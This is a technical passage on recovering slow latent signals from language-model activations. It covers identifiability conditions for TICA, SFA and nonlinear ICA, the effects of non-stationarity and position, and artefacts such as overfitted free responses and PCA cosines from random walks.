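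## What must hold about how signals are mixed for the slow ones to be recoverable?

Most of the methods so far assume that activations are a fixed mixture of underlying signals, but in a trained network nobody can check a method's output against the true signals. If two different sets of signals, each with its own mixing, would produce activations with exactly the same statistics, no method can tell which set is real, however much text the analyst collects. A model is identifiable if this cannot happen, apart from harmless differences such as the order, sign and scale of the signals. If a model is not identifiable, a method may return a blend of topic and register that is just as slow as either.

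### Linear mixing and distinct autocorrelations

The standard result for linear mixing needs only covariances. Let $x_t = A s_t$, where $A$ is an invertible matrix and the signals in $s_t$ have unit variance and are uncorrelated with one another at every lag. If no two signals have the same autocorrelation at the chosen lag $\tau$, then $C_0$ and $C_\tau$, the covariance matrices of $x_t$ at lags $0$ and $\tau$, determine all the signals up to order and sign. This result underlies the method of Molgedey and Schuster, the AMUSE algorithm of Tong and colleagues, and SOBI, which Belouchrani and colleagues published in 1997.

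The proof generalises the two-signal example, where whitening left the signals rotated by an unknown angle. Since $C_0 = AA^\top$, the matrix $U = C_0^{-1/2}A$ satisfies $UU^\top = I$, so the whitened activations are $z_t = U s_t$, where $U$ is a rotation (possibly with a reflection). Their lagged covariance is

$$\mathbb{E}[z_t z_{t+\tau}^\top] = U \begin{pmatrix}\rho_1(\tau) & & \\ & \ddots & \\ & & \rho_n(\tau)\end{pmatrix} U^\top.$$

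The columns of $U$ are the eigenvectors of this matrix, and the autocorrelations are its eigenvalues. When the autocorrelations are distinct, the set of unit eigenvectors is unique apart from their signs, so the matrix determines $U$, and $U^\top z_t$ recovers the signals. This second-order result holds for any number of Gaussian signals, whereas ordinary independent component analysis (ICA), which ignores the order of the data, can separate at most one Gaussian signal from the rest.

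If $\rho_1(\tau) = \rho_2(\tau) = \rho$, the proof fails at the last step. Every mixture $\cos\theta\, s_1 + \sin\theta\, s_2$ then has autocorrelation $\rho\cos^2\theta + \rho\sin^2\theta = \rho$, so any perpendicular pair of directions in that plane solves the eigenvalue problem, and the data determine only the plane. If topic and register both had an autocorrelation of 0.95, the outputs could just as well be "topic plus register" and "topic minus register".

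SOBI uses several lags at once, so it can separate two signals if their autocorrelations differ at any one of those lags. For example, signals with autocorrelations $0.9^\tau$ and $0.9^{\tau^2}$ are inseparable at lag 1, but at lag 5 their autocorrelations are 0.59 and 0.07. Two signals whose autocorrelations agree at every lag can be separated only by properties that covariances do not capture, such as a non-Gaussian distribution.

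With limited data, signals with nearly equal autocorrelations are almost as hard to separate as signals with exactly equal ones. If two independent Gaussian first-order autoregressive signals have autocorrelations of 0.95 and 0.94, the output for the slower one, estimated from 10,000 positions, will typically contain the other with a weight of about 0.23. If the autocorrelations differ by only 0.001, the estimated directions are practically arbitrary. In a layer with 2,304 coordinates, autocorrelations spread evenly between 0 and 1 would differ by about 0.0004 from one direction to the next. Most single directions in a ranking are therefore unreliable, but the subspace spanned by the slowest ones can still be stable if their autocorrelations are clearly higher than the rest.

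### Why independence is not enough for nonlinear mixing

If the mixing is a nonlinear function, $x_t = f(s_t)$, finding outputs that are fully independent of one another is not enough to identify the true signals. For example, suppose two signals are independent standard Gaussians, and their values at each position give a point in the plane. Suppose each point is then rotated around the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin, say one radian per unit. The original cloud of points looks the same in every direction and each point keeps its distance from the origin, so the new cloud has the same distribution. Its coordinates are therefore also independent standard Gaussians, yet each depends on both original signals.

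The example also covers non-Gaussian signals, because a monotonic function can turn any continuous signal into a Gaussian one. *Unsupervised Feature Extraction by Time-Contrastive Learning and Nonlinear ICA* (Hyvärinen and Morioka, 2016) calls the problem "seriously unidentifiable" without temporal structure.

Time helps because the swirl keeps the outputs independent only at a single position. If one original signal is slow and the other fast, the next value of each swirled output depends on the current values of both outputs. *Hidden Markov Nonlinear ICA* (2020) states the principle shared by methods that exploit this, which is that the signals must be independent of one another given some further observed variable, such as the part of the series a data point comes from or the activation one step earlier.

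### Three ways of using time

Time-contrastive learning, the method of Hyvärinen and Morioka, uses the part of the series. It cuts the series into segments and trains a neural network to guess which segment each data point comes from. The guess is a linear function of the features $h(x_t)$ in the network's last hidden layer. In their model, each signal $s_i$ has a different distribution in each segment $k$, with log-density $\lambda_i(k)\,q(s_i)$ plus a constant. If $q(s) = -s^2/2$, for instance, the signal is Gaussian and $\lambda_i(k)$ is the inverse of its variance in that segment. A perfect classifier with unlimited data would then satisfy

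$$w_k^\top h(x_t) + b_k = \sum_i \big(\lambda_i(k)-\lambda_i(1)\big)\,q(s_{i,t}) + c_k.$$

The unknown mixing function cancels because it is the same in every segment and the classifier depends only on ratios between segments. The features must therefore equal the values $q(s_i)$ up to a linear transformation, which linear ICA can undo.

The matrix of differences $\lambda_i(k)-\lambda_i(1)$ must have full column rank, where $\lambda_i(k)$ is the parameter that sets the distribution of signal $i$ in segment $k$. Take two signals and three segments, with inverse variances as the parameters. If these are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), the differences are (0, 0), (1, 1) and (2, 2), which have rank 1, so the method fails. If they are (1, 1), (2, 1) and (1, 3), the rank is 2 and the method succeeds. The signals must therefore vary from segment to segment in sufficiently different ways, and a signal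 whose distribution never changes cannot be recovered. The basic theorem covers changes in spread. An extension with several functions $q$ per signal also covers changes in mean, which better describe a signal such as topic.

Permutation-contrastive learning, which Hyvärinen and Morioka introduced in *Nonlinear ICA of Temporally Dependent Stationary Sources* (2017), uses the previous activation and works on stationary signals. It trains a classifier to tell real pairs of neighbouring data points from pairs whose second member comes from a random time. One condition is that each signal depends strongly on its own past. In lecture slides with the same title, Moniri states this as the requirement that the cross-derivative $\partial^2 \log p(s_t, s_{t-1})/\partial s_t\,\partial s_{t-1}$ exists, is continuous and is never zero. The dependence must also be "non-Gaussian enough", as *Nonlinear ICA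 Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018) loosely puts it. For a Gaussian signal with lag-one autocorrelation $\lambda$, the cross-derivative is the constant $\lambda/(1-\lambda^2)$. In that case the method undoes only the nonlinear part of the mixing and leaves a linear mixture, which TICA can separate if the autocorrelations differ. The theorem does not apply to a topic that jumps between a few fixed values, because such a signal has no smooth density.

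The contrastive loss of Temporal SAEs also favours true neighbours over random pairs, but this guarantee does not apply to it. The loss compares activations by cosine similarity, which does not change when both vectors are rotated in the same way. It therefore cannot distinguish the axes "topic" and "register" from the axes "topic plus register" and "topic minus register". In a Temporal SAE, only sparsity, reconstruction error and the non-negativity of activations can fix the axes.

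SlowVAE, by Klindt and colleagues, assumes that changes are sparse, so each signal stays almost still most of the time and occasionally jumps. *Towards Nonlinear Disentanglement in Natural Data with Temporal Sparse Coding* (2020) presents evidence that objects in natural video change this way, and proves that the signals are then identifiable up to order and sign. To see why sparsity helps, suppose topic jumps by 2 while register stays the same. The squared steps add up to 4. After a 45-degree rotation, each output jumps by $\sqrt2$ and the squared steps still add up to 4, so SFA scores both versions equally. The absolute steps add up to 2 before the rotation and 2.83 after it, so a penalty on absolute steps favours the original axes. If topic and register both jump by 1, the penalty favours the rotated version instead. The absolute steps add up to 2 on the original axes, but after the rotation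 only one output moves, by 1.41. A model with this penalty would therefore learn a blend of topic and register from a corpus where the two always change together.

### More signals than dimensions

All these theorems require the mixing to be invertible, which it probably isn't in a layer of a language model. Luo and colleagues, for example, assume about 21 signals per coordinate in the dictionaries they train on Pythia-160M. When there are more signals than coordinates, which researchers call superposition, the matrix $U$ in the linear proof has more columns than rows. Its columns then cannot all be perpendicular, and they are not the eigenvectors of the whitened lagged covariance.

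Three independent signals can be mixed into two coordinates so that no weighted sum of the coordinates isolates the slow one. For example, let $x_1 = s_1 + s_3$ and $x_2 = s_2 + s_3$, where all three signals have unit variance, $s_1$ has a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.95, and the other two have 0.2. Weights $(a,b)$ give the output $as_1 + bs_2 + (a+b)s_3$, so removing both fast signals requires $b = 0$ and $a + b = 0$, which removes $s_1$ too. The weights that give the slowest output are $(1, -\tfrac12)$. A third of that output's variance still comes from the fast signals, and its lag-one autocorrelation is 0.70. If the signals' autocorrelations decay geometrically, the output's implied timescale is 2.8 steps at lag 1 and 10.9 at lag 10, while the true timescale of $s_1$ is 19.5.

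Sparsity can make the signals recoverable, though linear methods cannot use it. If at most $K$ signals are active at any position, and any $2K$ writing directions are linearly independent, only one combination of signals can produce a given activation. This is because two different combinations would differ in at most $2K$ signals, and no non-zero mixture of $2K$ independent directions adds up to zero. With 20 active signals in 768 coordinates, this would require any 40 directions to be independent, which is plausible. But the argument assumes that the analyst already knows the writing directions, which an SAE has to learn from the same data. Lasting states also count toward the limit at every token, so a steady topic, language, register and page format would leave room for at most 16 word-level signals.

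### Writing directions that change with position

Linear mixing also assumes the same matrix $A$ at every position. Suppose a signal stays constant throughout a text, but the direction it is written in rotates within a plane by 10 degrees per position. The constant signal would then look like an oscillation, because every direction in that plane, pooled over positions, has the autocorrelation $\cos(10°\,\tau)$, which is 0.98 at lag 1, 0 at lag 9 and −1 at lag 18.

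Small models can use codes that depend on position. Cagnetta and Acevedo trained a transformer on synthetic sequences in which a hidden variable generates each pair of tokens, and fitted a separate mixing matrix at every position. The first layer encoded the current token at odd positions and the hidden variable behind the completed pair at even positions. Their decomposition of the autocorrelation also includes terms for pairs of different variables, so two correlated variables can raise the autocorrelation even if neither persists. This happens when one is written at the earlier position along the same directions as the other at the later position.

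An analyst can drop the assumption of a single matrix by comparing two fixed positions, say 100 and 109, across many texts. VAMP then finds separate weights for the earlier and later activations, so it would recover the constant signal in the rotating example. However, each text then supplies only one pair of activations.

### Signals that are correlated

SFA and TICA produce uncorrelated outputs, so these cannot match both topic and register if those two are correlated. For example, let register be $r = 0.6\,s + 0.8\,u$, where $s$ is the topic, with autocorrelation 0.95, and $u$ is the part of register that topic does not predict, with autocorrelation 0.5. The outputs are then $s$ and $u$. Neither output is register itself, which has an autocorrelation of 0.66, and labelling the second one "register" would be wrong because it omits the part that topic predicts. The two outputs still span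 the same plane as topic and register, so a probe trained on both can recover register exactly.

Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, include such dependence in the model. Their approach comes from causal representation learning, which tries to recover hidden variables together with the influences among them. The activations are a linear mixture $x_t = Az_t$ of signals that obey

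$$z_t = M z_t + \sum_{\tau=1}^{L} B_\tau\, z_{t-\tau} + \epsilon_t.$$

The matrix $M$ holds influences between signals at the same token, and these influences form no loops. The matrices $B_\tau$ hold influences from earlier tokens, and $\epsilon_t$ is fresh, independent noise.

In the preprint, Song and colleagues derived identifiability from a theorem for nonlinear models. In the conference version, they show that the theorem cannot apply to a linear model with any influence within a token, because one of its conditions is then impossible to meet. They instead use the lagged covariances and the non-Gaussian noise to prove a weaker result. This result requires the system to be stable, $A$ to have full column rank (so there can be no more signals than coordinates), $B_L$ to have full rank, and at most one component of the noise to be Gaussian.

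Even then, any invertible linear transformation of $z_t$ fits the data equally well. If $M$ is zero in both the true and the fitted model, only the order and sign of the signals remain undetermined. To recover individual signals when $M$ is not zero, Song and colleagues assume that each signal either influences no other signal at the same token or influences at least one signal that no other signal influences. They also fit the model with a sparsity penalty on $M$. If the signals instead influence one another only within groups, the method identifies the groups but not the individual signals in them. Topic and register might form such a group.

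The full-rank condition on $B_L$ is strict for text because it requires every combination of signals to have a direct influence $L$ tokens later. Song and colleagues use a lag of 20 tokens for language models, and a signal such as "this token is an article" probably has no direct influence that far ahead.

### Scale and tests

The linear model takes much less compute to train than earlier causal methods. It was trained on 50 million samples of synthetic data with up to 1,024 signals and as many coordinates, and the signals it recovered had an average correlation of about 0.9 with the true ones. A nonlinear method from the same field ran out of memory above 200 dimensions, and another did not scale beyond 16. But the synthetic sequences had only two time steps, so these results do not show whether the method recovers signals that last for hundreds of steps.

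Song and colleagues trained on 50 million tokens of activations from Pythia-160M, with lags of up to 20 tokens and 768, 3,072 or 6,144 features. The theorem allows at most one signal per coordinate, a limit that only the 768-feature version satisfies. Their main examples use 3,072 features, so the theorem's guarantee does not cover those features.

On SAEBench, a set of standard tests for SAEs, the model did about as well as existing designs. Its reconstruction error was 0.0108, compared with 0.0110 for a basic SAE and 0.0097 for a TopK SAE. Its automatic interpretability score was marginally the best of the three (0.688, against 0.679 and 0.682).

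Song and colleagues also tested whether the model finds relations they already knew about, such as "APPEALS" leading to "AFFIRMED" in court documents. They scored each relation by dividing its coefficient by the standard deviation of all the coefficients. The score was 19.95 for legal text, 8.63 for XML files and 2.66 for emails. A regression fitted to the features of an ordinary SAE scored below 1 in each case. Part of this gap probably comes from the model's sparsity penalty, which pushes most coefficients towards zero and so shrinks the standard deviation. They do not mention such a penalty for the regression.

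The reported relations, such as nationality adjectives leading to the nouns they describe (0.81), connect one feature to a different one. A slow signal would instead appear as a large coefficient from a feature to itself. Ranking the features by this coefficient would turn the model into a method for finding slow state. Unlike SFA and TICA, it could distinguish a feature that persists by itself from one that other features keep reactivating.

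## What goes wrong when activations are not stationary?

The proofs that slow signals are recoverable assume exact covariance matrices. In practice, we estimate these matrices by averaging over positions and texts. This average is accurate for each position only if the statistics stay the same along the text, and in language models they do not. SFA and TICA still return slow directions, but some may only track position in the text, and the estimated timescales can be badly wrong.

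### Stationarity, ergodicity and temporal mixing

For methods based on covariances, a signal is stationary if its mean, variance and covariance at each lag are the same at every position in the text. A signal that marks whether the current token is an article is close to stationary in ordinary prose, but the number of words since the start of the text is not, because its mean rises with position.

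Pooling positions to estimate $C_0$ and $C_\tau$ relies on stationarity, because TICA whitens the earlier and later members of each pair at lag $\tau$ with the same matrix. In a 512-token passage at lag 400, the earlier members come from positions 1 to 112 and the later ones from positions 401 to 512. Suppose a signal keeps the same value throughout the passage, but its amplitude in the activations is twice as large in the later positions. If its variance is 1 early and 4 late, the covariance is 2 and the average variance is 2.5, so TICA gives an autocorrelation of 0.8 instead of 1.

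A process is ergodic if the average along one long sequence equals the average over all possible sequences. A signal that is +1 throughout a text or −1 throughout it, depending on a fair coin toss, is stationary, since every position is equally likely to hold either value. But it is not ergodic, because its average over any one text, however long, is +1 or −1, while its average over all texts is 0.

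The topic of an encyclopedia article is constant within the article, so an analyst who has only one botany article cannot find the direction of the topic signal. The analyst needs articles on other subjects, because more botany articles would not add the missing variance. The precision of the estimate then depends on the number of documents. A sample of 4,000 documents with 1,024 tokens each contains about 4.1 million activations, but only 4,000 values of any state that lasts a whole document. With 50 documents, the differences between document averages span at most 49 dimensions.

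Temporal mixing is stronger than ergodicity because it requires the influence of the starting point to fade, so that distant stretches of a sequence act as independent samples. A signal that alternates between +1 and −1 from a random start is ergodic, since its average along any text approaches 0, but it does not mix, because its value at token 1 determines its value at token 1,001.

The more slowly a signal mixes, the fewer independent observations a sequence provides. If the autocorrelation is $\lambda^\tau$, then $N$ positions estimate the mean about as precisely as $N(1-\lambda)/(1+\lambda)$ independent observations would. For $\lambda = 0.95$, 10,000 positions are equivalent to about 256 independent observations. For $\lambda = 0.99$, a 512-token text is equivalent to fewer than three. Autocorrelation also makes covariance estimates less precise.

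### Evidence from Gemma and Llama

Lubana and colleagues tested whether activations in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B are stationary. To estimate how many dimensions the activations occupy at a given position, they averaged the squared cosine similarity between activations over pairs of texts and took the inverse. If the activations spread evenly over $k$ perpendicular directions, the average is $1/k$ and the inverse is $k$. The estimate rose steadily with position in both models.

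The estimate stayed nearly constant on a stationary surrogate made by shuffling the positions within each text. Shuffling gives every position the same distribution, so the estimate had to be flat there. The comparison shows only that the estimator does not by itself produce the growth seen in the unshuffled data.

Lubana and colleagues conclude that a model needs more concepts to describe later tokens. However, their measure uses second moments around zero, so it counts a vector shared by all texts as one dominant direction. If that vector accounts for 10% of the activations' squared length, the measure cannot exceed 100, and at 9% the limit is 123. A shared vector that weakens slightly along the text could therefore look like a growing number of concepts, though the activations would be non-stationary in either case.

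They also computed the cosine similarity between activations and those 5 to 20 positions earlier. This autocorrelation varied noticeably with position. Their surrogate replaces the values at each lag with their average over positions, so it is also constant across positions by design.

In the remaining test, Lubana and colleagues projected each activation onto the subspace spanned by the activations before it. A context of 500 tokens explained up to 80% of the variance. This test measures dependence between activations, though they present the result as further evidence of non-stationarity. The slow signal of the two-signal layer is stationary, yet its previous value explains 90% of its variance.

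A projection onto 500 dimensions also explains a good deal of the variance even when those dimensions are random. Lubana and colleagues plot a baseline of random directions, whose expected value is the number of directions divided by the number of coordinates. On average, 500 random directions capture 500/2,304, or 22%, of the variance in Gemma and 500/4,096, or 12%, in Llama. The curves fitted to the results for the context give 55% in Gemma and 59% in Llama at position 100, and 71% and 76% at position 500. In Gemma, adding 400 random directions to those from the first 100 tokens would account for 7 or 8 of the 16 or 17 points gained between the two positions.

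Random directions are also an easy baseline to beat, because most of the variance in real activations lies in a minority of directions that every text uses. Suppose 200 of Gemma's directions hold 70% of the variance and the rest is spread evenly. By my calculation, 500 independent activations from an unrelated text would then explain about 62%. Using such activations as the baseline would show how much of the 80% is specific to the text's own context. The projection also computes its coefficients from the current activation, so 80% is the share that the context can express, and a forecast from the context alone would explain less.

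### Position looks like a slow state

If some direction in a layer tracks position in the text, a slowness method will rank it above almost anything else. Scaled to unit variance, a signal that rises by the same amount at every token of a 1,000-token text has a mean squared step of $12/1{,}000^2 = 0.000012$, compared with 0.02 for a topic signal with a lag-one autocorrelation of 0.99. SFA therefore puts the ramp first. Converting the ramp's mean squared step into an implied timescale gives about 167,000 tokens, even though the text is only 1,000 tokens long.

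To measure how much of an activation depends on position, Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split the activation of text $c$ at position $t$ into four parts:

$$h_{c,t} = \mu + \mathrm{pos}_t + \mathrm{ctx}_c + \mathrm{resid}_{c,t}.$$

The global mean $\mu$ is the average activation over all texts and positions. The position part $\mathrm{pos}_t$ is the average over texts at position $t$, minus $\mu$. The context part $\mathrm{ctx}_c$ is the average over the positions of text $c$, minus $\mu$. The residual is what remains of the activation after subtracting all three. For example, suppose a coordinate has the values 1 and 5 at the two positions of one text, and 3 and 11 at those of another. The global mean is 5, the position parts are −3 and 3, and the context parts are −2 and 2. The residuals are 1 and −1 in the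 first text and −1 and 1 in the second.

Song and Zhong found that the position vectors trace a smooth curve, often a spiral, through a few dimensions. The table gives the estimated number of dimensions and the size of the position part, both averaged over layers. The size is the largest singular value of the position vectors relative to that of all the activations, after subtracting the global mean.

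| Model | Text | Relative size of position part | Estimated dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | OpenWebText | 0.84 | 11.4 |
| BERT | OpenWebText | 0.78 | 12.5 |
| BLOOM | OpenWebText | 0.30 | 10.2 |
| Llama 2 | OpenWebText | 0.14 | 9.4 |
| Llama 2 | WikiText | 0.07 | 8.7 |
| Llama 2 | GitHub code | 0.21 | 8.7 |

GPT-2 and BERT learn a vector for every position and add it to the token's vector at the input. Pythia and Gemma 2, the source of most results on slow features, use position only inside their attention layers, as does Llama 2. The position signal in these three models' activations is therefore probably small, but it can still rank as high as a large one if some set of weights isolates it, because whitening gives every direction the same variance.

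The curve also appears in text with no lasting content. When Song and Zhong ran BLOOM on sequences of random tokens, the position vectors still occupied about ten dimensions, and low frequencies accounted for 95.6% of their structure.

The context vectors contain something like a topic. In GPT-2, context vectors from the same document had an average cosine similarity of 0.44, compared with 0.10 for those from different documents. They were almost perpendicular to the position vectors, with an average cosine of 0.05. In Llama 2, the context and position vectors were further from perpendicular, with cosines from 0.19 to 0.32.

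The first token causes a different problem, because its activation often has a norm many times larger than the others. A signal that is large at token 1 and zero afterwards has a lag-one autocorrelation of practically 0, so TICA ranks it with noise. But its mean squared step is about 1 at unit variance, the same as for a stationary signal with an autocorrelation of 0.5, so SFA ranks it much higher. The rankings differ because the spike contributes to only one step, whereas the formula $D = 2C_0 - C_1 - C_1^\top$ counts every activation in two. If later tokens copy some of the first activation through attention, and copy less of it as the text grows, their activations also contain a smooth trend.

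The easy remedy is to drop the first token before computing the mean. Suppose the spike is 100 times the standard deviation of the other values and the text has 128 tokens. Including the spike in the mean shifts every other token by −0.78 standard deviations. Dropping the spike only after subtracting that mean leaves white noise with an apparent autocorrelation of 0.38 at every lag.

### Which mean to subtract

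The decomposition makes clear that an analyst can subtract three different means. Each choice decides which signals can count as slow.

Subtracting only the global mean leaves a plateau in the autocorrelation, like that of the botany feature earlier. If a value that stays constant within each document accounts for 30% of a direction's variance and the rest is white noise, the plateau is at 0.3, and the timescale at a threshold of $1/e$ is one token. If the constant share were 40%, the autocorrelation would never fall below the threshold and the timescale would be infinite. The height of the plateau describes such a direction much better than a timescale does.

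Subtracting each document's mean removes the constant value and also biases what remains, because the deviations within a document must add up to zero. The products of all pairs of different positions then average slightly below zero. For white noise in a document of $T$ tokens, the autocorrelation becomes $-1/(T-1)$, which hardly matters. For slow signals the bias is severe. The table shows the effect on a signal with $\lambda = 0.99$, whose true timescale is 100 tokens at a threshold of $1/e$:

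| Document length (tokens) | Share of variance in the document mean | Measured timescale (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 68% | 20 |
| 512 | 31% | 54 |
| 1,024 | 18% | 72 |
| 4,096 | 5% | 92 |

Short documents make slow signals look faster than they are. They also make signals of different speeds look more alike, because measured timescales can't be much longer than a fraction of the document's length. Comparing timescales across corpora makes sense only for documents of the same length.

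Subtracting each document's mean does not remove the effect of position, because the same ramp runs through every document. After this subtraction, a linear ramp in documents of 1,024 tokens has a timescale of about 220 to 260 tokens, depending on how the estimate handles having fewer pairs at longer lags. Mixtures of the three slowest time-lagged probes in Gemma had a similar timescale, so position may explain some of their slowness.

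Subtracting the average activation over texts at each position fully removes the effect of position only if position adds the same vector in every text. Any interaction between position and content stays in the residual. The subtraction can also remove content. For example, if web pages tend to begin with a menu and end with a copyright notice, the position average includes information about page format. Starting excerpts at random points in the documents reduces this problem, because position 1 is then no longer always the top of a page.

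The order of averaging also affects the measured autocorrelation. The informal Gemma experiment, *the residual stream has a geometry of time 1*, computes an autocorrelation curve for each document and then averages the curves, whereas TICA pools the covariances of all documents before normalising. Suppose a direction has variance 9 and autocorrelation 0.9 in a document with legal boilerplate, and variance 1 and autocorrelation 0 in another document. Pooling gives an autocorrelation of 0.81, while averaging the curves gives 0.45. Pooling favours states that are strong in a few documents, while averaging the curves favours states that are present in most of them.

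### Text runs in one direction

Even stationary signals can violate the assumption of symmetrised TICA that a sequence has the same statistics when read backwards. Suppose $a$ and $b$ are signals with unit variance and no memory of their own, but the value of $a$ at one token largely determines $b$ at the next, with a correlation of 0.8. In text, $a$ might mark prepositions and $b$ the words that follow them. The lagged covariance matrix and its symmetrised version are

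$$C_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.8 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \tfrac12(C_1 + C_1^\top) = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.4 \\ 0.4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The symmetrised matrix has eigenvalues 0.4 and −0.4, with outputs $a+b$ and $a-b$. An analyst would see a weakly persistent blend, although neither signal persists. VAMP, which uses singular vectors, correctly returns a singular value of 0.8, with $a$ as the earlier output and $b$ as the later one. The mismatch between the two outputs shows that $a$ is followed by $b$. A lasting state should have nearly the same weights for the earlier and later activations.

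Stationarity and reversibility thus justify different steps, which Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SelfTICA*, separate in their derivation. Their method trains a neural network on pairs of molecular configurations a fixed time apart. With the best linear predictor, minimising its loss amounts to maximising the VAMP score

$$\big\| C_{00}^{-1/2}\, C_{0\tau}\, C_{\tau\tau}^{-1/2} \big\|_F^2,$$

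the sum of the squared singular values, where $C_{00}$ and $C_{\tau\tau}$ are the covariance matrices of the earlier and later configurations and $C_{0\tau}$ is the covariance between them. Stationarity makes $C_{00}$ and $C_{\tau\tau}$ equal, so a single whitening suffices. Reversibility makes $C_{0\tau}$ symmetric, so the score becomes the sum of the squared TICA eigenvalues. Separate whitening also fixes the example of the signal that the network writes twice as strongly later on, since $2/\sqrt{1 \times 4} = 1$. It doesn't remove position, however, if the analyst pools pairs from all over the text, because a ramp still correlates almost perfectly with its later self.

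### Separating the stationary part

Stationary subspace analysis (SSA), which von Bünau and colleagues introduced in 2009, separates stationary signals from non-stationary ones, assuming that the data are a fixed linear mixture of the two. It cuts the series into segments and searches for weights whose output has the same mean and covariance in every segment.

For example, suppose a stationary topic signal $s$ is written in the direction $(1,0)$ and a position trend $n$ in the direction $(1,1)$. The weights $(1,-1)$ cancel the trend and return $s$, and only multiples of these weights give a stationary output. The weights $(0,1)$ return $n$ and $(1,0)$ return $n+s$, but both outputs are non-stationary, so stationarity can't distinguish the trend from the mixture. SSA can therefore identify the stationary signals up to a linear transformation, and it can identify the space in which the non-stationary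 signals are written, but not the individual non-stationary signals.

To remove position from activations, an analyst could run SSA with blocks of positions, pooled over many texts, as the segments, and then run SFA on the stationary outputs. Ten blocks give only nine differences between means, which may be too few to cover the roughly 9 to 13 dimensions that Song and Zhong estimated for the position curve, so the analyst might need more blocks or have to rely on the covariances. If the segments were successive stretches of one text, SSA would discard the topic whenever the text changed subject, because a slow signal can't be distinguished from a non-stationary one over a short enough window.

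### Eigenvalues that are not timescales

Molecular simulations can have a similar problem. Folding and binding happen so rarely that researchers often add an artificial force to make the molecule explore more shapes, and a changing force makes the trajectory non-stationary. Zhu and colleagues still apply TICA to features learned from such trajectories, but they do not interpret the eigenvalues as physical relaxation times. They use the outputs as coordinates that separate the slow states and as directions for pushing the molecule in further simulations.

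Their results support this division. For a variant of the small protein chignolin, they trained on a simulation that used a poorly chosen force and contained only a couple of folding and unfolding events. The slow direction they found closely resembled the one from a long simulation without any force. It was also useful, since pushing new simulations along it produced repeated folding, even though the original data could not give a reliable rate.

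A language model has no undisturbed trajectory for such a comparison, because its activations always start at position 1 and respond to text someone has written. An analyst can instead estimate the timescale separately at early and late positions, using the same number of tokens in each block. If the two estimates disagree, the pooled eigenvalue averages over different behaviours and should not be used as the timescale of either.

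## How can a real slow state be told from an artefact?

A trend with position is a real property of the activations, though few analysts are looking for it. A slow output can also come from the analysis itself, because SFA can produce one from noise and PCA produces wave-shaped components from almost any smooth trajectory. Even a real slow signal may correlate with an unrelated label.

### Slow outputs from pure noise

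If a text has 512 tokens and a layer has 768 coordinates, a weighted sum of the coordinates has 768 adjustable weights and only 512 values to match. Unless some tokens' activations are linear combinations of others, some choice of weights produces any zero-mean sequence of 512 values exactly. SFA then returns the smoothest sequences that satisfy its constraints, which are the same for a real text and for random numbers.

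Wiskott (2003), in *Slow Feature Analysis: A Theoretical Analysis of Optimal Free Responses*, worked out what these sequences are. He called them free responses because no input constrains them. On an interval of length $T$ they are

$$y_j(t) = \sqrt2\,\cos\!\Big(\frac{j\pi t}{T}\Big), \qquad j = 1, 2, \dots,$$

so the slowest output completes half an oscillation over the text, the next a full one, and so on. The half-cosine beats a straight ramp because it is steep only near zero, where a steep stretch adds most to the variance. Its mean squared step is $\pi^2/T^2$, or about $9.9/T^2$, compared with $12/T^2$ for the ramp.

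For the 512-token text, the slowest output has a mean squared step of 0.000038, which converts to an implied timescale of about 53,000 tokens. The tenth-slowest output has an implied timescale of 530 tokens, which is still longer than the text, and none of these numbers depends on the activations.

Wiskott trained a simulated network on patterns moving across an artificial retina and found that its outputs looked much like the free responses. He considered a perfect match a clear sign of overfitting, which happened when the network saw only three or four patterns. With 20 patterns, the outputs were noisier and the network generalised fairly well to new patterns. An output shaped roughly like a half-cosine may therefore be overfitted, but a real position trend looks similar. Applying the weights to new texts separates the two cases, because a position trend reappears and an overfitted output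 turns into noise.

SFA can overfit several short texts by finding outputs that are constant within each text. Such outputs have a mean squared step of zero if SFA ignores the steps between one text and the next, as it should. With ten texts of 50 tokens in 768 coordinates, it can find nine of them. They look like states held perfectly through each text, but they only distinguish the texts from one another.

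Overfitting fades gradually as the data grow. Suppose the activations are white noise with $d$ coordinates and $T$ positions, both large, and let $c = d/T$. Random-matrix theory then puts the highest lag-one autocorrelation that TICA will find at about $\sqrt{c(2-c)}$:

| Tokens per coordinate | Highest autocorrelation found in white noise |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.14 |
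| 1,000 | 0.04 |

In a layer with 2,304 coordinates, 23,040 tokens of noise would yield a direction with an apparent autocorrelation of 0.44. Regularisation lowers this figure.

### Counting independent observations

Real activations are worse than white noise in this respect, because neighbouring tokens partly repeat each other. The earlier formula for the number of independent observations applies to means, and covariances and correlations follow a slightly different rule. If two independent signals have autocorrelations $\lambda_1^\tau$ and $\lambda_2^\tau$, then $N$ positions determine the correlation between them about as precisely as

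$$N_{\mathrm{eff}} = N\,\frac{1-\lambda_1\lambda_2}{1+\lambda_1\lambda_2}$$

independent observations would. Only the product matters, so a slow signal paired with a memoryless one ($\lambda_2 = 0$) costs nothing. When both have $\lambda = 0.99$, 10,000 positions are worth about 100.

If every direction in a layer of 2,304 coordinates had $\lambda = 0.99$, about 2.3 million tokens would be needed to get ten independent observations per coordinate. Real layers need fewer tokens because most of their directions are faster. The formula assumes that the signals mix, so it does not apply to a state that lasts a whole document.

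### Why PCA turns smooth noise into waves

Random data can also produce clean curves, even when the method doesn't search for slow signals. In *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) simulated a point taking 1,000 independent random steps in 10,000 dimensions. The principal components of its path traced almost perfect cosines over time.

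In so many dimensions, the random steps are nearly perpendicular to one another. If each has length 1, the dot product between the points at times $s$ and $t$ is the number of steps they share, which is the smaller of $s$ and $t$. Every such walk therefore has nearly the same table of dot products, and the shape of the components over time depends only on this table. After centring, component $k$ follows $\cos(\pi k t/T)$ and holds a share of the variance equal to

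$$\frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}.$$

The first component explains 61% of the variance, the second 15% and the third 7%. An analyst who saw two components explain 76% of the variance would normally conclude that the trajectory has a simple structure. The first two components form a parabola when plotted against each other, which is easy to read as a system that leaves one state, passes through another and turns back.

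These cosines are the same curves as the free responses. The inverse of the matrix of dot products gives the summed squared steps of a curve, so the curves that account for the most variance in a random walk also change least.

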